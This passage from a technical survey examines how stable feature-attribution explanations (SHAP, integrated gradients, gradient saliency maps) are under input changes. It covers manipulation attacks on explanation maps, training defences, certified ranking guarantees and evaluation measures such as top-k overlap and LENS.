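Suppose the lender's classifier gives an average refusal probability of 0.30 and gives this applicant 0.75. Her SHAP values might be +0.30 for Savings, +0.20 for Income and −0.05 for Education, which add up to the difference of 0.45. The value for Savings means that it added 0.30 to the refusal probability, which a ranking of features cannot express. If a small change to her application turned the values into +0.17, +0.16 and +0.12, the total and the order would be the same. But Savings would contribute little more than half as much as before, and Education would raise the refusal probability instead of lowering it.

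Completeness also affects what a robustness test can reasonably demand. If the output doesn't change at all, the total is fixed, so the scores cannot all shrink together. But most tests require only that the predicted class stays the same. The applicant's refusal probability could fall from 0.75 to 0.55 in such a test, and her SHAP values would then have to add up to 0.25 instead of 0.45. For integrated gradients with a fixed baseline,

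$$\sum_i |\mathrm{IG}_i(x') - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)| \ge |F(x') - F(x)|.$$

A test that required a smaller ℓ1 distance would penalise the method for correctly reflecting a change in the prediction. Kiourti and colleagues use a stricter rule, comparing only inputs with similar logits, which would remove much of this problem.

The claim that a feature "added 0.3" depends on the baseline, which might be a black image for one user and an average over many inputs for another. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) covers random baselines, where the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. Changing the baseline can therefore change every score even if the input stays the same.

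Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total. In the example of $x_1x_2$, one could first raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raise $x_2$ from 0 to 0.8. The output would change only in the second step, so $x_2$ would receive the full 0.8 and $x_1$ nothing, and the total would still be correct. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. One of their own characterisations uses completeness and three other axioms to single out the method.

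Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, that are complete and linear, which means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing when a user tries to infer how the model behaves, for instance what the applicant should change to get a loan. So "Savings added 0.30" correctly accounts for part of the model's output, but it doesn't imply that more savings would have helped. A top-k list made from the same scores has the same weakness, so the objection doesn't favor ranking. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead, which can work better once the user's question is clear.

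### What the size of a gradient means

A defender of ranking can reply that much of the work on robust explanations uses plain gradients, which have no such total. For $F = x_1x_2$ at (1, 0.8), the gradient scores are 0.8 and 1.0, and their sum, 1.8, does not correspond to any difference in the output. Each score is still meaningful as a rate of change, but that rate depends on the feature's units. If the lender records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, the score for income becomes 1,000 times as large, which can also move income up the ranking.

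The overall scale of a gradient map is even harder to interpret because it depends on how certain the classifier is. In a two-class network that turns a raw score $z$ into a probability $p$ with the usual logistic function,

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If $\nabla z$ is the same for two inputs with these values of $p$, every saliency score is about 25 times smaller for the input on which the classifier is nearly certain. A reader might conclude that the features matter less, although the scores have the same proportions to one another.

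Most readers never see a saliency map's overall scale, because software usually normalises the map before displaying it. For this reason, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measure changes in "direction rather than magnitude". Normalising still preserves the proportions between features, since dividing 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 by the same number leaves one feature far ahead of the others. For gradient maps, the case for stable intensities is therefore a case for stable proportions.

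### Manipulated maps and the curvature of a network

An attacker may want to control the whole saliency map, not just disturb its top features. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that photographs can be altered to make their saliency maps match a picture of the attacker's choice. In one case the map displayed text stating that the explanation was manipulated.

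Their attack starts with an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, which in the main tests was the map of a different photograph. It then searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the saliency map and $g$ is the network's output. The first part makes the map look like the target. The second keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values, a stricter condition than keeping the predicted class, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Many networks use ReLU functions, which consist of straight lines and therefore have a second derivative of zero, so the search would have no slope to follow. During the search, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced them with the smooth softplus functions and then tested the altered image on the original network.

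The researchers attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six saliency methods, using VGG-16, then a widely used network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Attacks on three other networks gave comparable results. The researchers measured success by mean squared error, Pearson's correlation and structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two pictures. All three measures use the intensities, so they suit the harm the researchers had in mind.

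Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs with exactly the same output as $x$ form a surface, much as places at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is at right angles to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, in a network with softplus functions,

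$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the inputs. $C$ depends on the network's weights. A larger $\beta$ makes the softplus functions bend more sharply, bringing them closer to ReLU. Because $h$ has length one, the bound limits changes in the proportions between scores but not in their overall size.

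Based on this bound, Dombrowski and colleagues propose a remedy called β-smoothing. The developer keeps the original network for predictions but computes the map on a copy with softplus functions and a small $\beta$, around 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Attackers who knew about the smoothing and targeted it had much less success. β-smoothing also needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image.

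The drawback is that the smoothed map describes the copy, which may behave differently from the network that made the decision. When Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed a trained ResNet50, a common image network, its maps hardly changed under attack, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than chance. Dombrowski and colleagues would not have used such a copy for predictions, but a map from a network that can no longer classify images can hardly explain the original network's decision.

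The table gives these results and those for four other defences, all on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is the largest distance an attack could produce between two maps of length one, minus a penalty for changing the output. It ranges from 0 to about 2.

| Method | ResNet50 sensitivity | ResNet50 accuracy | Vision transformer sensitivity | Vision transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
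| No defence | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Smoothing before training | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Smoothing after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose training with a large learning rate. Bigger training steps steer a network away from sharply curved solutions, and the researchers prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. The large learning rate worked about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training roughly four times slower. The undefended vision transformer, a more recent type of network, was already fairly stable, so it had less to gain. The gains often did not extend to attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives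 to each part of an image.

Curvature can also give a guarantee for a single input. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, show that if the map changes linearly near $x$, then for every input change $\delta$ of ℓ2 length at most $\epsilon$,

$$\|I(x+\delta) - I(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max}\,\epsilon.$$

$\xi_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the map's matrix of derivatives can stretch a small change. A lender could use it to calculate how far an applicant's scores might move. The bound held in more than 10 million attacks. It is less useful if the attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, because the simplest version then grows with the square root of the number of features, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image. Wang and Kong derive a tighter version for that case. They also derive a version that accounts for the label staying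 the same, but it applies only to methods that satisfy completeness.

### Training against changes in the scores

While β-smoothing changes how software computes the map, other researchers changed the network's training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used the units of integrated gradients directly. (This is a different group from the one that later developed R2ET.) They apply the method to the classification loss $\ell$ and take the original input $x$ as the baseline for the altered input $x'$. By completeness, the resulting scores add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, the amount by which the input change increased the loss. Their simpler objective, IG-NORM, is

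$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\epsilon)} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\|_1\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct class and $N(x,\epsilon)$ for the permitted input changes. At each training step, an attack looks for the change with the largest total of absolute scores, and the network then learns to reduce that total.

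The absolute values are essential. Suppose an input change raises the loss by 5 through one feature and lowers it by 5 through another. The loss stays the same, so the prediction looks robust, but the explanation has changed by 10 units in total. If one replaces the ℓ1 size with a plain sum and sets $\lambda$ to 1, the objective becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\,[\ell(x') - \ell(x)] = \max_{x'}\,\ell(x'),$$

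which is ordinary adversarial training for robust predictions. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore see training for robust predictions as a weak form of training for robust explanations. A stronger version of their own method, IG-SUM-NORM, minimises the loss on the altered input plus the ℓ1 size of its scores.

*FAR* (2020), a general framework for this kind of training, explains how the ℓ1 size is a distance. With $x$ as the baseline, the map of $x$ is all zeros, so the ℓ1 size of the other input's map is its distance from the map of $x$. But a user would see two maps that share a fixed baseline, and the distance between those can be different. For $F = x_1x_2$ and a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have identical maps, with 0.5 for each feature. Integrated gradients from the first input to the second gives +0.75 and −0.75, an ℓ1 size of 1.5. Training could therefore penalise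 a change that doesn't appear in the user's map, although the inputs here are much further apart than those in an attack.

### Giving more weight to the important scores

An ℓ1 penalty treats equal changes equally, whether they affect a major feature or a minor one. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object to this on much the same grounds as the developers of R2ET did later, but they keep the intensities and weight the changes. For an original score $A_i$ and a change $\Delta_i$, they minimise

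$$\sum_{i \in P_1} |\Delta_i| + \sum_{i \in P_2} |A_i\,\Delta_i|.$$

$P_1$ contains the features whose scores were positive and have fallen, or were negative and have risen. $P_2$ contains those whose scores have moved further from zero. Sarkar and colleagues consider the changes in $P_2$ less harmful because they reinforce the original explanation.

This does not quite achieve their aim of protecting high-scoring features more carefully. A loss of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5 whether the feature is the leading one or a minor one. The weights apply only to scores that grow, so the penalty is very small when a minor feature grows, although that is how a new feature enters the top-k set. In the lender's six-feature example, the penalty is 1.0 for version A and 0.62 for version B. B scores better, as it did under ℓ1 distance, even though it is the version in which Spouse replaced Income in the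 top three.

They combine this penalty with a second one that changes the shape of the map. The second penalty converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and it is lower when the correct class's shares are concentrated on a few pixels and those of the most likely wrong class are spread evenly. For the correct class, training then favours a pattern like 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 over one like 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even if the network would otherwise have produced the second.

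Both groups tested their methods with integrated gradients maps and the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$ after the attack, where $k$ is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other three datasets. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | Sarkar and colleagues |
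|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 81.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 59.2 | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| GTSRB | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Flower | 8.1 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 69.5 |

The largest improvement was on Flower, where IG-SUM-NORM raised top-k overlap from 8.1% to 66.3% and lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 82.4%. Ordinary adversarial training accounts for most of that gain, since it reached 55.9% without any term for the explanation. Chen, Wu and colleagues state that their methods consistently stabilised explanations better than adversarial training did. This is true of top-k overlap, but IG-NORM had a slightly lower Kendall's correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778).

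Sarkar and colleagues also tested their two penalties separately. The weighted penalty kept 77.9% of the top features on MNIST and 79.1% on Fashion-MNIST, improving on IG-SUM-NORM despite its odd treatment of falling scores. But the penalty on the map's shape kept almost as many, 76.6% and 78.8%, even though it does not compare the maps before and after a change.

These figures give little direct support to the case for intensities. Both groups trained networks to limit changes in the sizes of the scores, but they reported success in top-k overlap and rank correlation. Their results show that such training can protect the top features, but not whether a score of 0.3 would stay close to 0.3 after an attack. Chen, Wu and colleagues give one hint that it might not. When training with IG-NORM ended on MNIST, the classification loss was typically about 1, but the ℓ1 norm of the attributions was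 still between 10 and 20, which they took as a sign that the optimisation had not worked very well. The distances measured by Wang and Kong and by Mehrpanah and colleagues are more direct evidence about intensities, although Mehrpanah and colleagues normalise the maps first.

### The same choice in predicting where people look

Researchers who predict human gaze have faced a similar choice of measure. In their field, "saliency" means where people look in a picture. One common score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a place where nobody did, so it depends only on the order of the values. Other scores, such as the correlation between the predicted map and a map of recorded gaze, depend on the values themselves. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge show in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* that no single map can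 do best on all of these scores, even if it comes from the true distribution of gaze. They recommend that models predict the probability of a look at each point, and that researchers derive a separate map from this for each score. When they did this for six models on 1,003 images, all the scores ranked the models in the same order. Saliency explanations have no recorded gaze to serve as a correct answer, but developers could still store the full intensities and derive a ranking or a heatmap as needed, whereas they could not recover the intensities from a ranking.

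## Why stable ranks depend on the gaps between scores

A ranking comes from the intensities, so it can change only if they do. How much they have to change depends on the gaps between them. In the lender's original map, Education scores 0.7 and Spouse 0.4, so the gap must shrink by 0.3 before the two can tie. Chen and colleagues base a guarantee on this fact in Proposition 4.5 of their 2024 paper. They argue for ranks and against score distances, but calculating their guarantee requires the scores.

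### How far an attacker must move the input

A runner who leads by 30 metres and loses at most 2 metres of that lead each second will stay ahead for at least 15 seconds. The same reasoning applies to two features, with the gap $h(x,i,j)$ as the lead and the distance that an attacker moves the input in place of time.

As before, $H_i(x)$ lists the rates at which feature $i$'s score changes with each part of the input. Adding up the changes along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

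$$h(x+\delta,i,j) = h(x,i,j) + \int_0^1 \big\langle H_i(x+t\delta) - H_j(x+t\delta),\, \delta\big\rangle\, dt.$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The size of that sum can never exceed the length of one list times the length of the other. The gap can therefore shrink by at most $r_{ij}\|\delta\|_2$, where $r_{ij}$ is the largest value of $\|H_i - H_j\|_2$ anywhere near $x$. It stays positive as long as this is less than the original gap, so the order of every pair survives if

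$$\|\delta\|_2 < \min_{i,j} \frac{h(x,i,j)}{r_{ij}}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. No attack within that distance can change the order, whatever search method the attacker uses. (Chen and colleagues also include changes of exactly this size, but those can produce a tie.)

Suppose the lender wants to protect only the top three features and finds the following rates, which are invented for illustration. Pairs involving Race and Age are safer than these.

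| Pair | Gap | Fastest rate | Gap divided by rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and Spouse | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Income and Spouse | 0.4 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Savings and Spouse | 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 |

The certified radius is 0.08. Education's score is closest to Spouse's, but Income is easier to overtake because its lead can shrink faster. Dividing the smallest gap by the fastest rate would give 0.06, which is also safe but smaller than necessary. Proposition 4.5 covers the whole ranking, so it would also include pairs such as Income and Education, which are only 0.1 apart, even though their order doesn't affect the top-three set.

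If Spouse also scored 0.7, its gap to Education would be zero, and so would the certified radius. An arbitrarily small change to the application could then put Spouse ahead, unless the two scores always change by the same amount.

The ranking alone does not show how easily it could change. Two applicants could both receive the list Savings, Income, Education, although Education leads Spouse by 0.3 for one and by 0.003 for the other. If their scores change equally fast, Education is guaranteed to stay ahead of Spouse over only a hundredth of the distance for the second applicant. A lender that wants to guarantee the list therefore has to know the intensities, even if it never discloses them.

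Chen and colleagues adapted their proof from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which used it to protect predictions. The gap in that paper is the predicted class's lead over another class. The 2017 version also includes a limit that the formula in Proposition 4.5 omits. The guarantee cannot extend beyond the distance $R$ from the input within which the rates were checked. A lender that had checked the rates only up to 0.05 could guarantee 0.05, not 0.08. Checking a larger neighbourhood may turn up faster rates, which would shrink the guarantee, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the $R$ that gives the largest guarantee. They also show that their bound is exact for linear classifiers. The bound for saliency rankings is likewise exact if the saliency scores change linearly with the input.

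The hard part is finding the fastest rate. Hein and Andriushchenko worked it out for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Saliency scores add a difficulty because they are already gradients, so their rates of change are second derivatives. Wang and Kong (2023) point out that these can be zero in ReLU networks. The gradient then stays constant over a region and jumps at its edge. Putting a rate of zero into the formula would give an infinite radius, although the ranking could change at the next jump. The guarantee therefore needs a smooth network, such as one with softplus functions.

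### What an average gap can hide

Chen and colleagues report in the 2022 version of their paper that training a network for a large certified radius, using the ratio of gap to rate as the objective, hardly converged. They blame the second-order term in the ratio's denominator. R2ET instead targets ranking thickness, separately rewarding wide gaps and penalising fast changes.

Chen and colleagues considered a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, before they chose the average gap as a trainable form of thickness. A sigmoid is almost flat for wide gaps, so it would give training very little slope there. The average gap avoids this problem, but it no longer measures how often the order holds.

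Doubling every score, at the original input and at all nearby ones, doubles the thickness without changing any ranks. The certified radius stays the same because the gaps and the rates both double. Similarly, in a two-class network, the gradient maps of the probability and of the raw score differ only by the factor $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Both maps put the features in the same order at every input, so their rankings are equally hard to attack, but the gaps in the probability map are at least four times smaller. Thickness is therefore a poor way to compare maps unless they have the same scale.

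R2ET's loss has the same weakness when the scores are not normalised. If the reward for wide gaps exceeds the penalty on the Hessian, a network can lower its loss by making all its gradients larger, although this does not change the radius. The classification loss limits how much the gradients can grow.

The average can also hide a lost feature. In version B of the lender's example, the average is still 0.40 after Spouse has overtaken Income. If Savings then doubled from 1.2 to 2.4, the average would rise to 0.80, above the original map's 0.67, even though Income would still rank below Spouse.

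Averaging along the path to a changed input also hides reversals. Suppose Income leads Spouse by 0.4, and this lead shrinks at a steady rate of 5 per unit of distance. The order reverses at a distance of 0.08, but the average gap along the path stays positive until 0.16, where Spouse leads by 0.4. Between those distances, thickness is positive although the applicant would already see the wrong order.

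Chen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that the sum of all gaps is unsuitable for their theoretical analysis because an attacker who minimises it can reach a point where small steps no longer reduce the sum, without having reversed any pair. Their theory therefore treats each pair as a separate goal for the attacker, but the ranking attack in their experiments minimises the sum. They noted in 2022 that minimising the sum is enough to attack some explanations, which leaves open how many more top features a better attack would remove.

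Their measurements also suggest that the worst nearby input matters more than the average one. They estimated thickness from random noise in two ways, as the mean over several noisy inputs and as the minimum. The minimum correlated more strongly with the number of steps an attacker needed in all seven combinations of network and dataset. For R2ET on COMPAS, the correlation was 0.58 with the minimum and 0.31 with the mean.

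The thickness values for MNIST are further evidence that Chen and colleagues published shares, not average gaps. The values lie between 0.96 and 1, although the maps were normalised. If they divided each map by its sum, the mean score of the top 50 pixels, and therefore the average gap, could be at most 0.02. If they divided by the highest score instead, average gaps this close to 1 would require almost all the top pixels to score close to 1 and almost all the others close to 0. If the values are shares, their strong correlations with attack steps support the original definition of thickness, not the average gap from which Chen and colleagues derived R2ET's loss.

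### Cosine similarity as a stand-in for rank correlation

Wang and Kong started from ranks but arrived at a measure of intensities when they chose cosine similarity as a trainable substitute for Kendall's correlation. The theorem behind this choice, in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, requires non-negative scores, which in practice means taking absolute values. It also requires a chain of maps from the better map $X$ to the worse map $X'$. Each step in the chain must either swap two scores or shrink one, without increasing the cosine similarity with the original map $Y$. In a numerical search, Wang and Kong found such chains at least 80% of the time for maps with up to ten features. They expect larger maps to have many more possible chains, but they assume that one exists rather than proving it.

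The proof treats the two kinds of step separately. Suppose a step swaps the scores of Savings and Spouse. This lowers the cosine similarity only if $Y$ ranks those two features in the same order as the map did before the swap. The swap then reverses a pair that agreed with $Y$, and the features ranked between them cannot offset this loss. Any swap that lowers the cosine similarity therefore also lowers Kendall's correlation, whatever $Y$ is, which is stronger than the theorem requires.

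The effect of shrinking a score is less certain. Suppose Savings shrinks until it falls just below Income, so that only this pair changes order. If cosine similarity drops, Savings has a fairly high score in $Y$, but not necessarily a higher one than Income. If the scores in $Y$ all come from the same distribution, Savings is at least as likely to score above Income in $Y$ as below it. This is why the theorem holds only on average.

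The theorem's average also doesn't describe an attack, because it fixes the two changed maps and varies the original at random, while an attacker starts with a fixed original and searches for the changed map that does the most damage. Suppose the original scores are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04. Changing them to 0.90, 0.04 and 0.05 gives a cosine similarity of 0.9999 but reverses one of the three pairs, so Kendall's correlation falls to 0.33. Changing them to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 preserves the order, so Kendall's correlation is 1, but cosine similarity falls to 0.71. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the large scores, so reversing two small scores that differ by 0.01 barely changes it.

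Wang and Kong use the theorem to justify a training loss for integrated gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x},y) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}))\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss from an existing adversarial training method, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered input. The added term is zero when the two maps point in the same direction. To save time, Wang and Kong reuse the inputs that the existing method generates to attack the prediction, so training does not search for the largest possible change in the explanation.

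Wang and Kong explain the effect of the added term through the network's neurons. The gradient depends on which ReLU neurons are active. For a one-layer network with random weights, they show that the cosine similarity of two maps approximately measures how much the sets of active neurons for the two inputs overlap. Raising this similarity therefore encourages the network to treat the two inputs in the same way.

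They added the term to three training methods and attacked the resulting networks with 200 steps of the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The basic method trains on attacked inputs. TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs for the original and altered inputs, and MART uses a similar penalty that is larger when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The table shows the percentage of top-k features that stayed in the top k after the attack, without and with the cosine term, using $k=100$ for the first two datasets and $k=1000$ for CIFAR-10.

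| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 34.4 → 33.4 | 32.0 → 53.4 | 72.2 → 73.4 |
| TRADES | 36.4 → 56.1 | 57.0 → 80.6 | 78.3 → 80.3 |
| MART | 32.5 → 37.3 | 58.6 → 58.0 | 76.1 → 76.6 |

With the cosine term, top-k overlap fell slightly in two of the nine cases and Kendall's correlation fell in one, from 0.185 to 0.158 for basic adversarial training on MNIST, although Wang and Kong write that the term improved both measures. With TRADES, the term more than doubled Kendall's correlation on the two simpler datasets but raised it only from 0.690 to 0.694 on CIFAR-10. IG-SUM-NORM, which limits an ℓ1 size, almost matched that CIFAR-10 result, with an overlap of 78.7% and a correlation of 0.690. These 2022 experiments show that training on intensities can make ranks much more stable, even though neither the theorem nor the loss guarantees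 stable ranks for a particular map.

### When stable intensities guarantee stable ranks

For a given map, let $g$ be the gap between the lowest score in the top-k set and the highest score outside it. If every score changes by less than $g/2$, the top-k set cannot change. In the lender's original map, $g$ is 0.3, so if every score changes by less than 0.15, Savings, Income and Education stay above 0.55 and the other three features stay below it.

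The same reasoning gives a limit for each measure of distance. An attacker can create a tie with the least change by altering only the two scores on either side of the boundary. Lowering Education by 0.15 and raising Spouse by 0.15 creates a tie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.21 and an ℓ1 distance of 0.30. For cosine similarity, the limit also depends on the length $\|a\|_2$ of the original list of scores.

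| Measure | The top-k set cannot change if the measure is | Limit for the lender's top three |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any one score | below $g/2$ | 0.15 |
| ℓ2 distance | below $g/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.21 |
| ℓ1 distance | below $g$ | 0.30 |
| Cosine similarity | above $\sqrt{1 - g^2/(2\|a\|_2^2)}$ | 0.992 |

Staying within these strict limits is sufficient but not necessary to keep the same top three, since Version A kept them with an ℓ2 distance of 0.60 and a cosine similarity of only 0.96. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 does not guarantee the top three here. The guarantee that Wang and Kong later proved for the cosine similarity of smoothed maps therefore protects the top-k set only when the guaranteed similarity exceeds this kind of limit.

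A guarantee on distance becomes a guarantee on the top-k set in the same way. Wang and Kong's 2023 bound limits the ℓ2 distance between two maps to $\xi_{\max}\epsilon$ if the map changes linearly near the input. The top-k set is then safe whenever

$$\epsilon < \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\xi_{\max}}.$$

Under the same assumption, the pairwise method in Proposition 4.5 gives a radius at least as large, because the gap between two features' scores can never shrink faster than $\sqrt{2}\,\xi_{\max}$. The radius is often larger because the method uses each pair's own rate. Both calculations divide a gap by a rate of change, although Wang and Kong aimed to limit distances and Chen and colleagues aimed to preserve ranks.

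Stable ranks do not guarantee similar saliency intensities. Consider two MNIST maps whose scores each add up to one. In the first, a single pixel has almost the entire score, while in the second, all 784 pixels have almost equal scores. Tiny differences between scores can keep the pixels in the same order in both maps, so every rank is stable. Yet the ℓ1 distance between the maps is close to 1.997, out of a maximum of 2, and their cosine similarity is only about 0.04.

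Wide gaps between scores make the ranking more stable, but they also let the scores change more without affecting it. Savings leads Spouse by 0.8 in the lender's map, so it could fall from 1.2 to 0.5 and remain in the top three if the other scores stayed the same. A network with even wider gaps would be safer against an attack on its top features, but an attacker could also change those features' scores by more without altering the list the applicant receives.

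## How the choice of k and neighbouring features change the verdict

The lender's features have names, so the applicant reads a different reason if Spouse replaces Income in the top three, whereas a pixel is only a position in a picture. Suppose a map's top 20 pixels form the upright stroke of a handwritten 1, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. If every high score moves one pixel to the right, a viewer still sees a highlighted stroke in almost the same place, but top-k overlap falls from 100% to zero. A solid block of 7 by 7 pixels that makes the same move keeps six of its seven columns, so its overlap is still 86%. Small shifts therefore reduce top-k overlap most for thin lines and for speckled maps, whose top pixels rarely touch.

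### Noise, attacks and nearby pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise pushed most of the top 1,000 pixels out of the top 1,000 while the heatmap kept its overall shape. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, conclude from similar results that top-k overlap makes saliency methods look more fragile than they are. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in ImageNet photographs, only 26% of the top pixels in a ResNet50's integrated gradients maps stayed in the top-k set.

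They also claim that random noise can be as strong an attack as the established ones. The fuller results in the 2023 version of *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* mostly contradict this. Across ten networks, each tested with two deliberate attacks, noise lowered the average overlap more than the attack did in only one of the 20 comparisons. That comparison used a network with standard training on Fashion-MNIST, where the overlap was 54% after noise and 56% after the mass-center attack. On the same network, the overlap was 38% after the top-k attack, which targets the top pixels directly.

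The proposed replacement is a family of measures called LENS, short for "locality-sensitive". Let $S$ be the original top-k set and $T$ the new one, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. Then

$$\text{LENS recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie near an original one, and precision is the share of original top pixels that lie near a new one. With $w=0$, both equal top-k overlap. With $w=1$, the stroke that moved sideways scores 100% on both.

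The table gives average percentages for integrated gradients maps of networks with standard training. The window is 3 by 3 pixels for the first two datasets, 5 by 5 for Flower and 7 by 7 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Change to the image | Top-k overlap | LENS recall | LENS precision | LENS recall, diverse pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 74 | 88 | 98 | 68 |
| MNIST | Top-k attack | 46 | 62 | 94 | 66 |
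| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 54 | 94 | 95 | 83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-k attack | 38 | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| Flower | Noise | 82 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Flower | Top-k attack | 18 | 41 | 51 | 95 |
| ImageNet | Noise | 31 | 85 | 85 | 87 |
| ImageNet | Top-k attack | 5 | 28 | 32 | 73 |

The ImageNet rows are the best evidence for LENS. Both noise and the attack ruined the map when judged by overlap, but LENS recall distinguishes them because most of the top pixels moved only a little under noise and much further under the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, even the attack mostly moved pixels to nearby positions.

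Kamath and colleagues stress that LENS precision stayed above 90% on MNIST. However, recall was only 62% after the attack, so more than a third of the new top pixels were not next to any of the old ones. Such additions don't lower precision as long as some new pixels remain near the originals. In one MNIST example, the researchers judged that one noisy map looked less like the original than another did. Its top-k overlap was also lower (0.62 against 0.68), but its LENS score was slightly higher (1.00 against 0.99).

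The choice of measure can also change which network looks more robust. Adversarial training lowered the overlap of ResNet50's integrated gradients maps under noise from 26% to 19%, but raised the LENS score from 71% to 73%.

For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its window before ranking the pixels. The new ranks therefore depend on the intensities as well as the original ranks. They prove that this averaging never increases the ℓ2 distance between two maps, so existing limits on that distance also hold for the averaged maps.

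### Diverse pixels and matches by chance

A second problem is that the top pixels often cluster in one part of an object. Kamath and colleagues propose a "diverse" top-k set to avoid this. They take the highest-scoring pixel, rule out all others in the window around it, take the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeat until they have $k$. This doesn't always give the highest total score of any set spaced in this way, although they state that it does. If three adjacent pixels in a row score 5, 6 and 5 and all others score zero, the procedure with $w=1$ and $k=2$ takes the 6 and then a zero, for a total of 6, while the two outer pixels total 10.

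Combining diversity with LENS can raise scores sharply. For one attacked Flower image, overlap was 14%, LENS recall with a 5 by 5 window was 40%, and LENS recall with diverse pixels was 95%. But many of these matches could occur by chance. If the 1,000 pixels were scattered at random, their 25-pixel windows would cover about 79% of a Flower image's 16,384 pixels, so an unrelated set of pixels would score about 79%. Spacing the pixels out raises this further because the windows overlap less. On ImageNet, an unrelated set would score about 62% if its pixels were randomly scattered and, by a rough estimate, a little over 70% if they were spaced out. The attacked ImageNet maps scored 73%, so this measure hardly distinguishes them from unrelated maps.

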